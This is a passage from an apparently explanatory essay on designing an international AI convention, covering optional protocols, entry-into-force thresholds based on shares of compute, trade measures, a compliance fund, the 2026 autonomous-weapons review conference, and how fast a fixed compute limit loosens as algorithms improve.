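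The United States accepted Protocol III with a reservation, a statement by which a state excludes or changes a rule as it applies to that state. It reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians where it judged that they would cause fewer casualties or less damage than other weapons. At least ten European governments objected, several because they said the reservation defeated the protocol's purpose. The protocol still took effect between those governments and the United States, which remains among the 117. A state that can choose both its protocols and the rules within them has two ways to avoid a ban. The Vienna Convention allows no reservations, and the sample convention's protocols should do the same.

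Human-rights treaties use a third rule, the optional protocol, which a party to the main treaty may decline. In practice this resembles the ozone and climate rule, but a human-rights treaty already contains detailed duties, which still bind a state that declines its protocols. A party to the sample convention that declined both protocols would have agreed only to cooperate, report incidents and provide a contact point.

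The drafter must also decide whether only states can join. The weapons convention is open only to states. The Vienna Convention also admits regional economic integration organisations, chiefly what is now the European Union. To avoid double counting, it does not add an organisation's ratification to those of its members, and it bars the organisation from voting if they vote. The sample convention needs similar wording, since the EU has already banned some of the practices in the rights protocol and could hardly stay outside it.

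### Whether an optional ban reaches the states that practise what it bans

The Second Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a good test because it bans a practice that some governments openly defend. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1989 by 59 votes to 26, with 48 abstentions. Parties must not execute anyone and must abolish the death penalty. When a state joins, but not later, it can make a reservation for the most serious military crimes in wartime. The protocol took effect in July 1991 after ten ratifications. It now has a little over 90 parties, roughly half as many as the covenant, which has more than 170.

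The half that has not joined includes the states that matter most. Amnesty International recorded at least 1,518 executions in 15 countries in 2024, not counting the thousands it believes China carried out. None of the 15 had joined the protocol. Some, such as China and Saudi Arabia, are not parties to the covenant either, while the United States, Iran, Iraq and Vietnam have joined the covenant but not the protocol.

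So the protocol has mostly bound governments that had already stopped executing people. Joining can still matter, because a government that has given up a practice can use a treaty to make it harder for its successors to resume it. Mongolia joined in 2012 with the death penalty still in its criminal code, and removed it in 2017. The Philippines abolished capital punishment in 2006 and joined the following year. When its House of Representatives voted in 2017 to bring back the death penalty, opponents argued that the country had promised under the treaty not to, and the bill stalled in the Senate. It is hard to tell how much the protocol contributed in either case, since Mongolia's president had opposed executions for years and the Philippine bill had other opponents.

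The rights protocol would probably follow this pattern. Governments that depend on mass surveillance would decline to join, and most early parties would be states with little or none of it. The protocol would still have modest benefits. It would protect people in those states from mass surveillance by a later government, and it could give a country in transition, as Mongolia was, a commitment to sign up to.

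The same pattern would make the frontier protocol ineffective. If every state joined except those where companies train frontier models, the protocol would ban something that wasn't happening in any of its member states, and the danger would remain. So unlike the rights protocol, the frontier protocol can't work with just any group of members.

### An example with 100 states

To see whether a minimum like the one in the weapons convention would bring in more of the right states, suppose there are 100 states. Fifty would accept only the rights protocol, 20 only the frontier protocol, 15 both and 15 neither. Assume for now that no state will accept a protocol it dislikes to get one it wants.

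If states can choose freely, the rights protocol gets 65 parties (the 50 states that want only that protocol and the 15 that want both), and the frontier protocol gets 35 (the 20 that want only that one and the same 15). The 15 states that want neither can still join the framework. If the convention requires states to join at least two protocols and only two exist, only the 15 states that want both will join the convention. The rights protocol then loses 50 parties and the frontier protocol loses 20.

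Adding a third protocol that is easy to accept lets states choose between the two serious bans again. It might ban something nobody intends to do, as Protocol I of the weapons convention nearly did. Both groups then join the easy protocol, and the 50 states add only the rights protocol while the 20 add only the frontier one. The minimum is still in the text, but it no longer pushes any state towards a serious ban it would otherwise have declined.

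| Rule | Framework | Rights protocol | Frontier protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, including neither | Up to 100 | 65 | 35 |
| At least one protocol | 85 | 65 | 35 |
| At least two, and only two exist | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| At least two, with an easy third | 85 | 65 | 35 |

The assumption behind these figures is too strict. Governments often accept terms they dislike as the price of a treaty they want, and a minimum is meant to exploit this. Let *p* be the share of the 50 rights-only states that would accept the frontier protocol as the price of entry, and *q* the share of the 20 frontier-only states that would accept the rights protocol. With a minimum of two out of two, both protocols then have the same membership:

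15 + 50*p* + 20*q*

If the two shares are equal, the frontier protocol has more parties than under free choice once the shares pass 20/70, or about 29%, while the rights protocol does only once they pass 50/70, or about 71%. Between those values, tying the two protocols together helps the frontier ban at the expense of the rights ban. At 40%, for example, each protocol has 43 parties, which is eight more than under free choice for the frontier protocol and 22 fewer for the rights protocol.

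The shares are unlikely to be equal, though. A ban on social scoring works without other countries, so a state would lose little by being kept out of the rights protocol, and *p* is probably low. Frontier limits depend on rivals, so a state that wants them might accept the rights protocol to get them, and *q* could be high. If all 20 frontier-only states give way and none of the 50 rights-only states do, each protocol ends up with 35 parties, which is no change for the frontier protocol but a loss of 30 for the rights protocol.

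Counting member states also makes the minimum look more effective than it would be. Most of the states that joined the frontier protocol because of the minimum would have no frontier developers, so their joining would not put any more training runs under the limit. The case for the minimum would be stronger if a country with large AI companies badly wanted the rights protocol and could get it only by accepting frontier limits, but it is difficult to think of such a country.

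Requiring each state to join at least one protocol would ensure that every party to the framework had accepted some prohibition, and neither ban would lose any parties. But it would keep out the 15 states that want neither protocol. Those states would then have no duty to report serious AI incidents, and if one of them had frontier developers, its reports might be among the most useful the framework could collect. The sample convention therefore sets no minimum number of protocols.

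### What brings a protocol into force

The simplest rule is that an agreement takes effect once a set number of states have joined it. The weapons convention needed 20 ratifications, and each of its protocols needs 20 states to accept it. The Vienna Convention also needed 20, but its protocols need only 11 unless they set a different rule. The climate convention has no default for its protocols, so each one sets its own condition.

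If a protocol takes effect after a set number of ratifications, Monaco's ratification has the same weight as the United States'. This does no harm in the rights protocol. But where limits put a country at a disadvantage unless its competitors accept them too, negotiators have also required that the parties account for a minimum share of the regulated activity.

According to UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together represented two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The Vienna Convention also needed enough ratifications of its own. If these conditions were not met by that date, the protocol would take effect 90 days after they were. It took effect on time, with about 30 parties that accounted for more than 80% of consumption. Because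 the shares were based on 1986, the year before the protocol was agreed, no government could increase its weight by consuming more during ratification.

Kyoto's condition for taking effect was similar but had a very different result. *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* (UN News, 2004) explains that 55 parties to the climate convention had to ratify, including developed countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. To prevent arguments about each country's share, the negotiators attached a table of the shares to the conference report, *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (UNFCCC). The United States accounted for 36.1%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Australia 2.1%.

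At first no country could block the protocol alone. A 55% rule can do without 45% of emissions, and even the United States had less than that. Then President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, which left 63.9%, only 8.9 points more than the protocol needed. Russia's share was nearly twice that margin:

100 − 36.1 − 17.4 = 46.5

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the developed countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States (36.1%) refused, Russia (17.4%) could block the protocol, because ratification by every other developed country would still have left it 8.5 points short. Australia (2.1%) refused as well, and a less noticed effect was that Japan (8.5%) could also have blocked it, since the remaining countries accounted for only 53.3%. Japan ratified in June 2002.

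The number of states no longer mattered after Iceland became the 55th party in May 2002. By October 2004 the protocol had the backing of 126 countries, according to PBS (2004), but it still bound nobody. Shortly before Russia ratified, fDi Intelligence's *Russia gets closer to Kyoto* reported that the parties accounted for 44% of emissions, though it wrongly described this as a share of global emissions. The figure matches the table, which gives 44.4% without the United States, Australia and Russia.

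Russia used its position to win EU support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). BuildingGreen's *Russia Tentatively Commits to Kyoto* (2004) reported that the EU agreed to support the bid only if Russia ratified, and President Vladimir Putin said publicly that the EU's flexibility in the trade talks could only help. Russia had little to lose by then, because its industry had shrunk so much since the Soviet period that its emissions were far below the 1990 level at which Kyoto capped them. The 1990 base year gave Russia a veto based partly on emissions it no longer produced. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February.

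### Who could block a frontier protocol

If a protocol takes effect only after countries with at least *T* percent of the world's AI compute have joined, any country with more than 100 − *T* percent can block it alone by staying out.

Estimates of countries' shares of AI computing power are rough and go out of date quickly. In April 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated from a dataset of large AI computing clusters that the United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners may disclose less than American ones. It recorded where the machines were, not who owned or rented them. Companies have built a great deal since, so these figures are at best a starting point for late 2026.

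| Required share of compute | United States can block alone | China can block alone | All other countries together can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (Kyoto's figure) | Yes | No | No |
| Two-thirds (Montreal's figure) | Yes | No | No |
| 88% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under a two-thirds rule, the United States would keep its veto unless its share of the world's AI compute fell from about three-quarters to below a third. That veto comes mainly from the country's share of compute, whereas Russia's veto over the Kyoto Protocol came from the rule for entry into force. Without the 55% condition, Kyoto could have begun in 2002 and covered a substantial part of developed countries' emissions. A frontier protocol that began without the United States would cover perhaps a quarter of the world's AI compute, whatever its rule for entry into force.

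The rows for Montreal's and Kyoto's figures show a different problem. On these estimates, the United States meets either condition by itself. If ten small states also joined to reach the required number of ratifications, the protocol would stop American companies from training above the limit while Chinese companies could continue. No American government is likely to ratify on those terms. It would wait for China, and China would have as much reason to wait for the United States. The rule therefore needs to delay the limits until both countries have joined.

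On the 2025 figures, any required share above 85% and up to 90% would do this without giving the rest of the world a veto. But that range is only five points wide, much narrower than the uncertainty in the data. If China's true share were 10%, an 88% rule could be met without China. A more reliable rule would start the prohibitions once every state with at least a tenth of the world's AI compute had ratified. The negotiators could list those states in an annex on the day the protocol opened, much as the Kyoto negotiators fixed their emissions table, to prevent later arguments about the measurements.

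The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a discouraging precedent for such a list. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. A list of two states is much easier to complete than one of 44, but either government could still keep the protocol from taking effect by refusing to ratify it.

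The protocol can limit the damage in two ways. First, it can split its duties, so that reporting large training runs and setting up the approval body begin after ten ratifications, and only the prohibitions are delayed until the listed states ratify. The approval body would then have staff and some experience by the time the prohibitions took effect. Second, the protocol can let willing states apply it early among themselves. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, had demanding conditions for entry into force but allowed any state to waive them for itself, and most of the region did so long before the conditions were met. Countries that host few large training runs would lose little by doing the same.

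The list would also become outdated. A Gulf country, for example, might pass a tenth of the world's compute three years after signature and not be on it. It would have no veto over the start of the prohibitions, but they could start without it. A review every two years could add such states until the prohibitions begin. Because this could postpone the start repeatedly, the review should require a decision by the protocol's parties rather than happen automatically.

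### Trade limits on non-parties

Once a protocol is in force, states that stayed out can profit from the restraint of those that joined. Montreal's negotiators used trade restrictions to address this. The 1987 text, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of entry into force. Later stages covered products that contained the substances and possibly products made with them. Parties also had to discourage exports of the relevant technology and give no new subsidies for it. Non-parties that could show they fully complied with the limits could be exempted from the import bans, which made the measures easier to defend as protection for the ozone layer rather than punishment for not signing.

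Most of this has a counterpart in AI, though some parts fit better than others.

| Montreal's measure against non-parties | Possible counterpart in the frontier protocol | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No imports of controlled substances | No sale or use of models trained above the limit without approval | Partly: companies can obey, but a copied model crosses borders without passing customs |
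| No exports of controlled substances | No exports of advanced AI chips, and no renting of large amounts of compute | Well for chips, which are physical and come from few factories |
| No imports of listed products containing them | No software or devices with such a model inside | Partly: a supplier can hide which model it uses |
| Possible limits on products made with them | Limits on goods that a company designed with such a model | Badly: the product may carry no trace of the model |
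| Discourage exports of technology | No exports of chip-making equipment | Well: very few firms make the most advanced machines |
| No new subsidies or export credits | No public finance for large data centres in non-parties | Well |

Montreal's parties gave up on the fourth measure in 1993, when they concluded that it was not feasible to restrict products made with the substances but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. It would be even harder to detect that an engineer had used a prohibited AI model to make a product.

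The trade measures probably helped to make the ozone regime nearly universal. South Korea, whose exports included cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, as the measures on products were approaching. But cheaper substitutes and financial aid arrived in the same years, so the effects are hard to separate. The measures also worked because countries already in the regime made up most of the market. If a few small countries ban trade with everybody else, they mainly hurt themselves.

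This limits what trade measures could do for the frontier protocol. If its prohibitions take effect only once the United States and China have joined, trade measures that take effect at the same time can't be used to press either country to join. Their purpose would be to stop developers from moving data centres to countries outside the protocol. The main reason for either of the two largest powers to join would have to be that the protocol also restrains the other. Trade could still give China a further reason. It has faced American restrictions on advanced AI chips since October 2022, and a promise to relax them for parties that accept inspection might do more to persuade it than a threat of further restrictions. But it is uncertain whether any American administration would offer this, since Washington also treats the chip controls as a source of military advantage.

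Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it is not a UN member, and China would object to its joining a treaty open to "states". The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply is also worded for states. Taiwan takes part in the WTO as a "separate customs territory" and in some fisheries agreements as a "fishing entity". The frontier protocol would need a similar provision for its chip measures to cover the most important supplier.

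Under the current version of UNEP's *Article 4*, a state is treated as a non-party only for the substances whose controls it has not accepted. The two AI protocols should work the same way. A state that declined the rights protocol but accepted the frontier limits should have full access to chips. Cutting it off would in effect restore the two-protocol minimum, because states would have to join both protocols to keep that access.

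The rights protocol needs trade measures less, but its parties might still ban exports of tools for practices they prohibit at home. Access to data could also be an incentive to join. Under its data protection law, the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and when judging adequacy it takes into account whether a country has joined the Council of Europe's data protection convention. It could also take into account membership of the rights protocol.

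### A fund for countries that join

Despite the threat of trade restrictions, China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They consumed few CFCs per person in 1987 but planned to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of households. The protocol already gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet its limits. In 1990 the parties agreed to add the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay developing ones the agreed extra costs of complying, such as converting a factory to another coolant. Seven developed and seven developing countries share control of the fund's executive committee. The parties set the first three-year budget at $160 million, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

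The Fund paid for something specific and measurable in countries whose future consumption could have undone everyone else's cuts. An AI fund would have to be as selective. Most developing countries would give up nothing by accepting the frontier limits, so compensating them for lost training runs makes no sense. A fund could instead provide the conditional benefits that Villalobos and Maas propose, by offering parties subsidised computing time, approved models and help running their own safety tests. It could also pay for the inspectors and record-keeping that the protocol requires.

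The most useful recipients would be countries with cheap power and land, where a developer might go to escape the limit. Some, like the Gulf states, are rich and would want chips more than grants. Others could be open to an offer worth more than a developer would pay in rent and taxes. No one has worked out what such offers would cost, and developers' budgets are now very large, so the fund couldn't rely on outbidding them.

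Putting the fund in the frontier protocol would give states a financial reason to accept the frontier limits, which they wouldn't have if any party to the framework could draw on the fund. The framework can keep its general duty to cooperate on access to AI, as long as the money and computing time come through the protocol.

### The membership clauses

The sample convention now gains these provisions:

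- **Framework, Article 6 (joining).** Any state may join, and so may a regional organisation with authority over the subject. A party may accept both protocols, one or neither, on joining or later. Only parties to the framework may join a protocol, and only parties to a protocol decide on matters under it.
- **Framework, Article 7 (entry into force).** The framework takes effect 90 days after the tenth ratification. This is half the number the Vienna Convention needed. No protocol takes effect before the framework.
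- **Rights protocol.** It takes effect after ten ratifications, as the death-penalty protocol did. Parties may make no reservations.
- **Frontier protocol, start.** Reporting duties and the approval body begin after ten ratifications. The prohibitions begin when every state listed in an annex has ratified. The annex names the states with at least a tenth of the world's AI compute, and any other party may waive the wait for itself. Parties may make no reservations.
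- **Frontier protocol, non-parties.** From the day the prohibitions begin for all parties, they restrict exports of advanced chips, chip-making equipment and large-scale computing to non-parties, except those that accept the same limits and inspections. Special terms allow Taiwan to take part.
- **Frontier protocol, fund.** Parties that need help receive computing time, approved models and the costs of inspection.

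## Deciding how prohibitions are adopted and updated

The sample convention lets each government choose which protocols to join, but a protocol's text must first be adopted, and its parties must later keep it up to date. Treaty bodies usually make such decisions by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state formally objects. This lets a government with mild reservations stay silent, but it also lets any one government block the text. Majority voting removes that veto, but the outvoted governments may refuse to join, and they may be the ones whose participation matters most for a frontier ban.

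### Consensus in the weapons convention

Under Article 8 of the weapons convention, a conference "may agree" on amendments and new protocols. The parties have always taken this to require consensus, meaning that no party objects, although the article doesn't use that word.

Their best result under this rule came in October 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used such a weapon in war, though a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. Sweden and the Red Cross had campaigned for the ban for years, but the United States began supporting it only weeks before it was adopted without a vote. The ban also took little away from armies, because it covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. Armies can still use the laser range-finders and target markers they rely on, even if one of these blinds somebody by accident.

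Anti-personnel mines were harder to ban because many armies depended on them. In May 1996 the parties agreed by consensus on stricter rules, such as requiring that metal detectors be able to find the mines, but not on a ban. That October, Canada invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the defence of South Korea, did not get them and stayed out. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty.

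Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and often leave unexploded ones behind, followed the same course. A review conference in November 2006 agreed only to keep discussing them. Norway opened separate talks three months later, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The weapons convention's parties kept trying to write their own protocol, mainly for the big military powers that had rejected the ban. In 2011 about fifty governments blocked the draft because it would have permitted most newer cluster munitions. A consensus rule can therefore also let supporters of a strong ban block a weaker one.

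About 160 states now belong to the landmine treaty and about 110 to the treaty on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia, China and India belong to neither, and the United States broke no treaty it had joined when it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. States that left the consensus forum agreed on bans within about 15 months of the first invitation, but those bans do not bind the largest military powers.

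### The road to the 2026 Review Conference

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over.

The group's mandate changed slowly. Under the 2021 mandate, the group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Under the 2023 mandate, it was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). "Instrument" is a deliberately neutral word for a text that may or may not be legally binding. The parties' annual meeting did little to speed up the process. In 2025 they cut it from three days to one and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

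Support for a binding treaty grew much faster. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70. But the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted only 66 of these as parties to the weapons convention, just over half of the convention's 128 parties.

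The UN General Assembly can decide by majority, and the proposal appeared to have far more support there. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. These figures come from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

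During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The looser wording seems safer, because a state that is open to talks has not promised to accept their outcome.

### What the conference decided

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. They had circulated their plan in October, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The United States wanted a non-binding text within five years. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a third proposal, for a protocol by 2028.

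| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

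In its working paper, the United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia also held that existing law on the conduct of war was enough, but it objected to negotiating at all. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

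That detail comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account of the last night of talks. It was published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Friday afternoon the draft used the term "framework protocol", which nobody could explain, since the weapons convention is itself a framework. Supporters of a treaty then gave up one word after another. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

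Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats who spoke to the *Guardian* accused Russia of deliberate filibustering and said the Americans were looking for a statement that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The outcome was closer to the American position than to any other, although its deadline is three years earlier than the Americans proposed.

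The experts must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding its nature in advance. The instrument should set out which principles and requirements of the existing law of war apply to these weapons and how states can put them into practice. The experts must also consider whether that law needs further development and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The parties will hear a progress report on 10–12 November 2027 and receive the final report in 2028. The next review conference is due in 2031.

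A dispute over procedure damaged the rest of the conference. Observer organisations such as the European Union have long been allowed to speak at these meetings. The day before the opening, diplomats expected Russia to object to this, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Russia blocked the agenda on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and the parties never adopted either the agenda or the rules of procedure. They therefore could not carry out the conference's purpose, a formal review of how the convention and its five protocols were working. The dispute over who could speak on autonomous weapons thus also stopped the review of the rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks moved behind closed doors, and on the last day Egypt,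 still only a signatory, protested loudly against the exclusion of non-members.

### Progress or delay

Officials presented the result as progress. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, said it showed that diplomacy could still deliver "concrete results" in a divided world (Reuters, carried by Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more guarded, speaking of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty, because Secretary-General Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin this year (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*,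 2026).

The experts, who previously had to collect elements for a text, now have to write the text itself, in two years instead of three. The conference also endorsed the elements they had agreed in September. Under these, responsibility for using an autonomous weapon cannot pass to the machine, and armies should limit the weapon's targets, area and period of operation, keep it under responsible human command, and be able to deactivate it where feasible.

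After the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the parties had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It had already complained that the September elements mostly restate general principles. They leave out a widely supported ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, called the new mandate "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

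The critics have the better argument on the decision rule. The experts must agree on their report by consensus, and the parties who receive it in 2028 also decide by consensus. A government that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can therefore block a protocol in 2028. The new mandate makes it more likely that a text will be finished, but not that it will be binding.

### Montreal's adjustments

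The American argument that binding rules are slow to change applies to most treaties. The Montreal Protocol has an answer to it, because its parties can change some of its rules for everyone without asking any parliament to ratify the change. These changes are called adjustments, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Expert panels review the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years.
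2. A party proposes a new limit or date, and the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the parties meet.
3. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones.
5. The UN notifies every government, and six months later the change binds all parties, including any that voted against it.

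The double majority in the fourth step replaced an earlier rule, under which the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption. Both rules prevent many governments with little at stake from imposing costs that only a few others would bear.

Parties used adjustments to tighten the protocol quickly. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, the first generation of substitutes, by ten years. The parties adopted all of these adjustments by consensus and have never held a vote on one. It is hard to know how much the possibility of a vote contributed. Substitutes were getting cheaper, which made agreement easier, but a government that knows it can be outvoted also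 has a reason to bargain instead of refusing.

Adjustments can change the amounts and dates only for substances that the protocol already controls. Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. In October 2016, the parties amended the protocol in Kigali, Rwanda, to cover HFCs, a later group of refrigerants, because they are powerful greenhouse gases, although they do not harm the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, and it did so on 1 January 2019. The United States ratified it in 2022, and more than 160 parties have now done so.

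The division makes constitutional sense because a parliament that ratifies the protocol accepts in advance that the parties may change certain numbers, but does not accept bans on things the protocol has never mentioned. Even this limited advance consent can cause problems in domestic law. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that a different type of decision by Montreal's parties, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not law that American courts could enforce. Adjustments work better in the United States because the Clean Air Act requires the government to speed up its own phase-out when the protocol's schedule gets stricter. A frontier protocol would need similar laws in the countries where developers train their models.

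Like the ozone treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its parties change the lists of controlled chemicals without ratification. After the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in March 2018, the parties added that family of nerve agents in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, took part in the decision. This precedent is more encouraging for AI than the ozone one, because the chemicals were a security matter and the parties were deeply divided.

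Other treaties let a state opt out of amendments. Amendments to the main convention on safety at sea take effect on a set date unless enough governments object, and a government that objects is usually not bound. Shipping states introduced this method in 1974, after a series of amendments to the previous convention never got enough ratifications to take effect. Allowing opt-outs would be dangerous in a frontier protocol, because the country with the most advanced developers could accept the original limit and opt out of every later one.

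### Kyoto's eight-year wait

The Kyoto Protocol's first set of emission limits ran out at the end of 2012, and its parties could set new ones only through an amendment ratified by three-quarters of them, or 144 of 192. They adopted the Doha Amendment on 8 December 2012, with limits for 2013 to 2020. The 144th ratification came on 2 October 2020, and the amendment took effect 90 days later, on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

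The damage was smaller than it might appear from the dates, because the European Union and some others applied their new limits from the start under their own laws, while Japan and Russia had refused to take on new ones at all. But no country had a legal duty under the amendment until it was nearly useless. The threshold was part of the cause, because the limits on Europe could not become legally binding under the amendment without the 144, most of which were developing countries with no limits of their own and little reason to hurry.

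Consensus also proved fragile at Doha. The conference's president, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah of Qatar, declared the amendment adopted before Russia could register its objection. Russia complained that he had broken the rules. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine blocked the agenda of one of the two permanent committees that prepare decisions for both the convention and the protocol, and the committee lost its whole two-week session. The governments had no voting rule to fall back on, because the convention had left that rule to its parties' first meeting, in 1995, and they have still not agreed on one.

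### What delay does to a compute limit

The frontier protocol's compute limit stands in for a level of ability, and the two drift apart because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less calculation. If algorithms become *r* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a training run at the limit achieves what would have taken

*r*^*t* times the limit

with the methods in use when the parties set it.

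With *r* = 3, an update that takes eight years, as the Doha Amendment did, lets the permitted level grow by a factor of 3⁸, or about 6,600. If the update takes six months, the factor is √3, or about 1.7.

The assumed rate is close to a published estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range was wide, from 5 to 14 months.

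| Halving time | Gain per year | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 116 |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 28 | About 600,000 |

The central estimate lowers the eight-year figure from 6,600 to about 4,100 and hardly changes the six-month figure. The uncertainty in the rate matters more than the difference between 2.8 and 3. The slowest and fastest rates give similar results over six months, but over eight years their results differ by a factor of about 5,000, which no negotiator could sensibly allow for in advance.

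These data end in 2023, and the rate may have changed since. In 2025, Ho and others used a broader set of tests and got higher estimates, but these were roughly consistent with the earlier ones. At a factor of 10 a year, a six-month delay would more than triple what the limit permits. However, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many of the measured gains come from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. If a treaty holds training runs to a fixed size, gains beneath the limit might therefore be slower than the historical average.

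Montreal's procedure also takes longer than six months, because that figure counts only the wait after a decision. A proposal must circulate for six months before the meeting, so a new rule takes effect at least a year after it is proposed. If the problem appears just after the deadline for proposals, the parties have to wait for the following year's meeting, and the total delay approaches two years. By then, the permitted level would have grown eightfold at the central estimate. The frontier protocol needs a shorter cycle, with meetings every six months and notice periods of weeks.

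### A limit that falls by itself

The protocol can also reduce the harm from delay by making the limit fall automatically. The Montreal Protocol's original text set a timetable of cuts that needed no further decision, and a compute limit could work the same way. If the limit fell by two-thirds each year unless the parties decided otherwise, a yearly tripling of efficiency would leave the permitted level of ability unchanged. If efficiency grew 5.3 times a year, the permitted level would still rise, but by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

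A fixed limit becomes looser in effect each year as efficiency improves, so a government that wants a looser rule only has to block every decision. If the limit falls automatically, blocking every decision leaves that government with a stricter rule, and it has to persuade the others if it wants relief. Automatic cuts would make the protocol much harder to ratify, though, because governments would be accepting years of tightening based on an uncertain estimate of efficiency gains. The parties should be able to slow or stop the cuts if those gains slow down.

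The cuts also can't go on forever. If the limit started at 10²⁶ operations and dropped by two-thirds a year, it would fall below the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, about 3 × 10²³, after a little over five years. After eight years it would be about 1.5 × 10²², which is within reach of many companies and universities. The approval body would then have far more runs to examine, and inspectors far more computers to watch. Adjustments can therefore keep a compute limit meaningful for some years, but the parties would eventually need other measures, such as tests of what a model can do.

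### Choosing a rule for each decision

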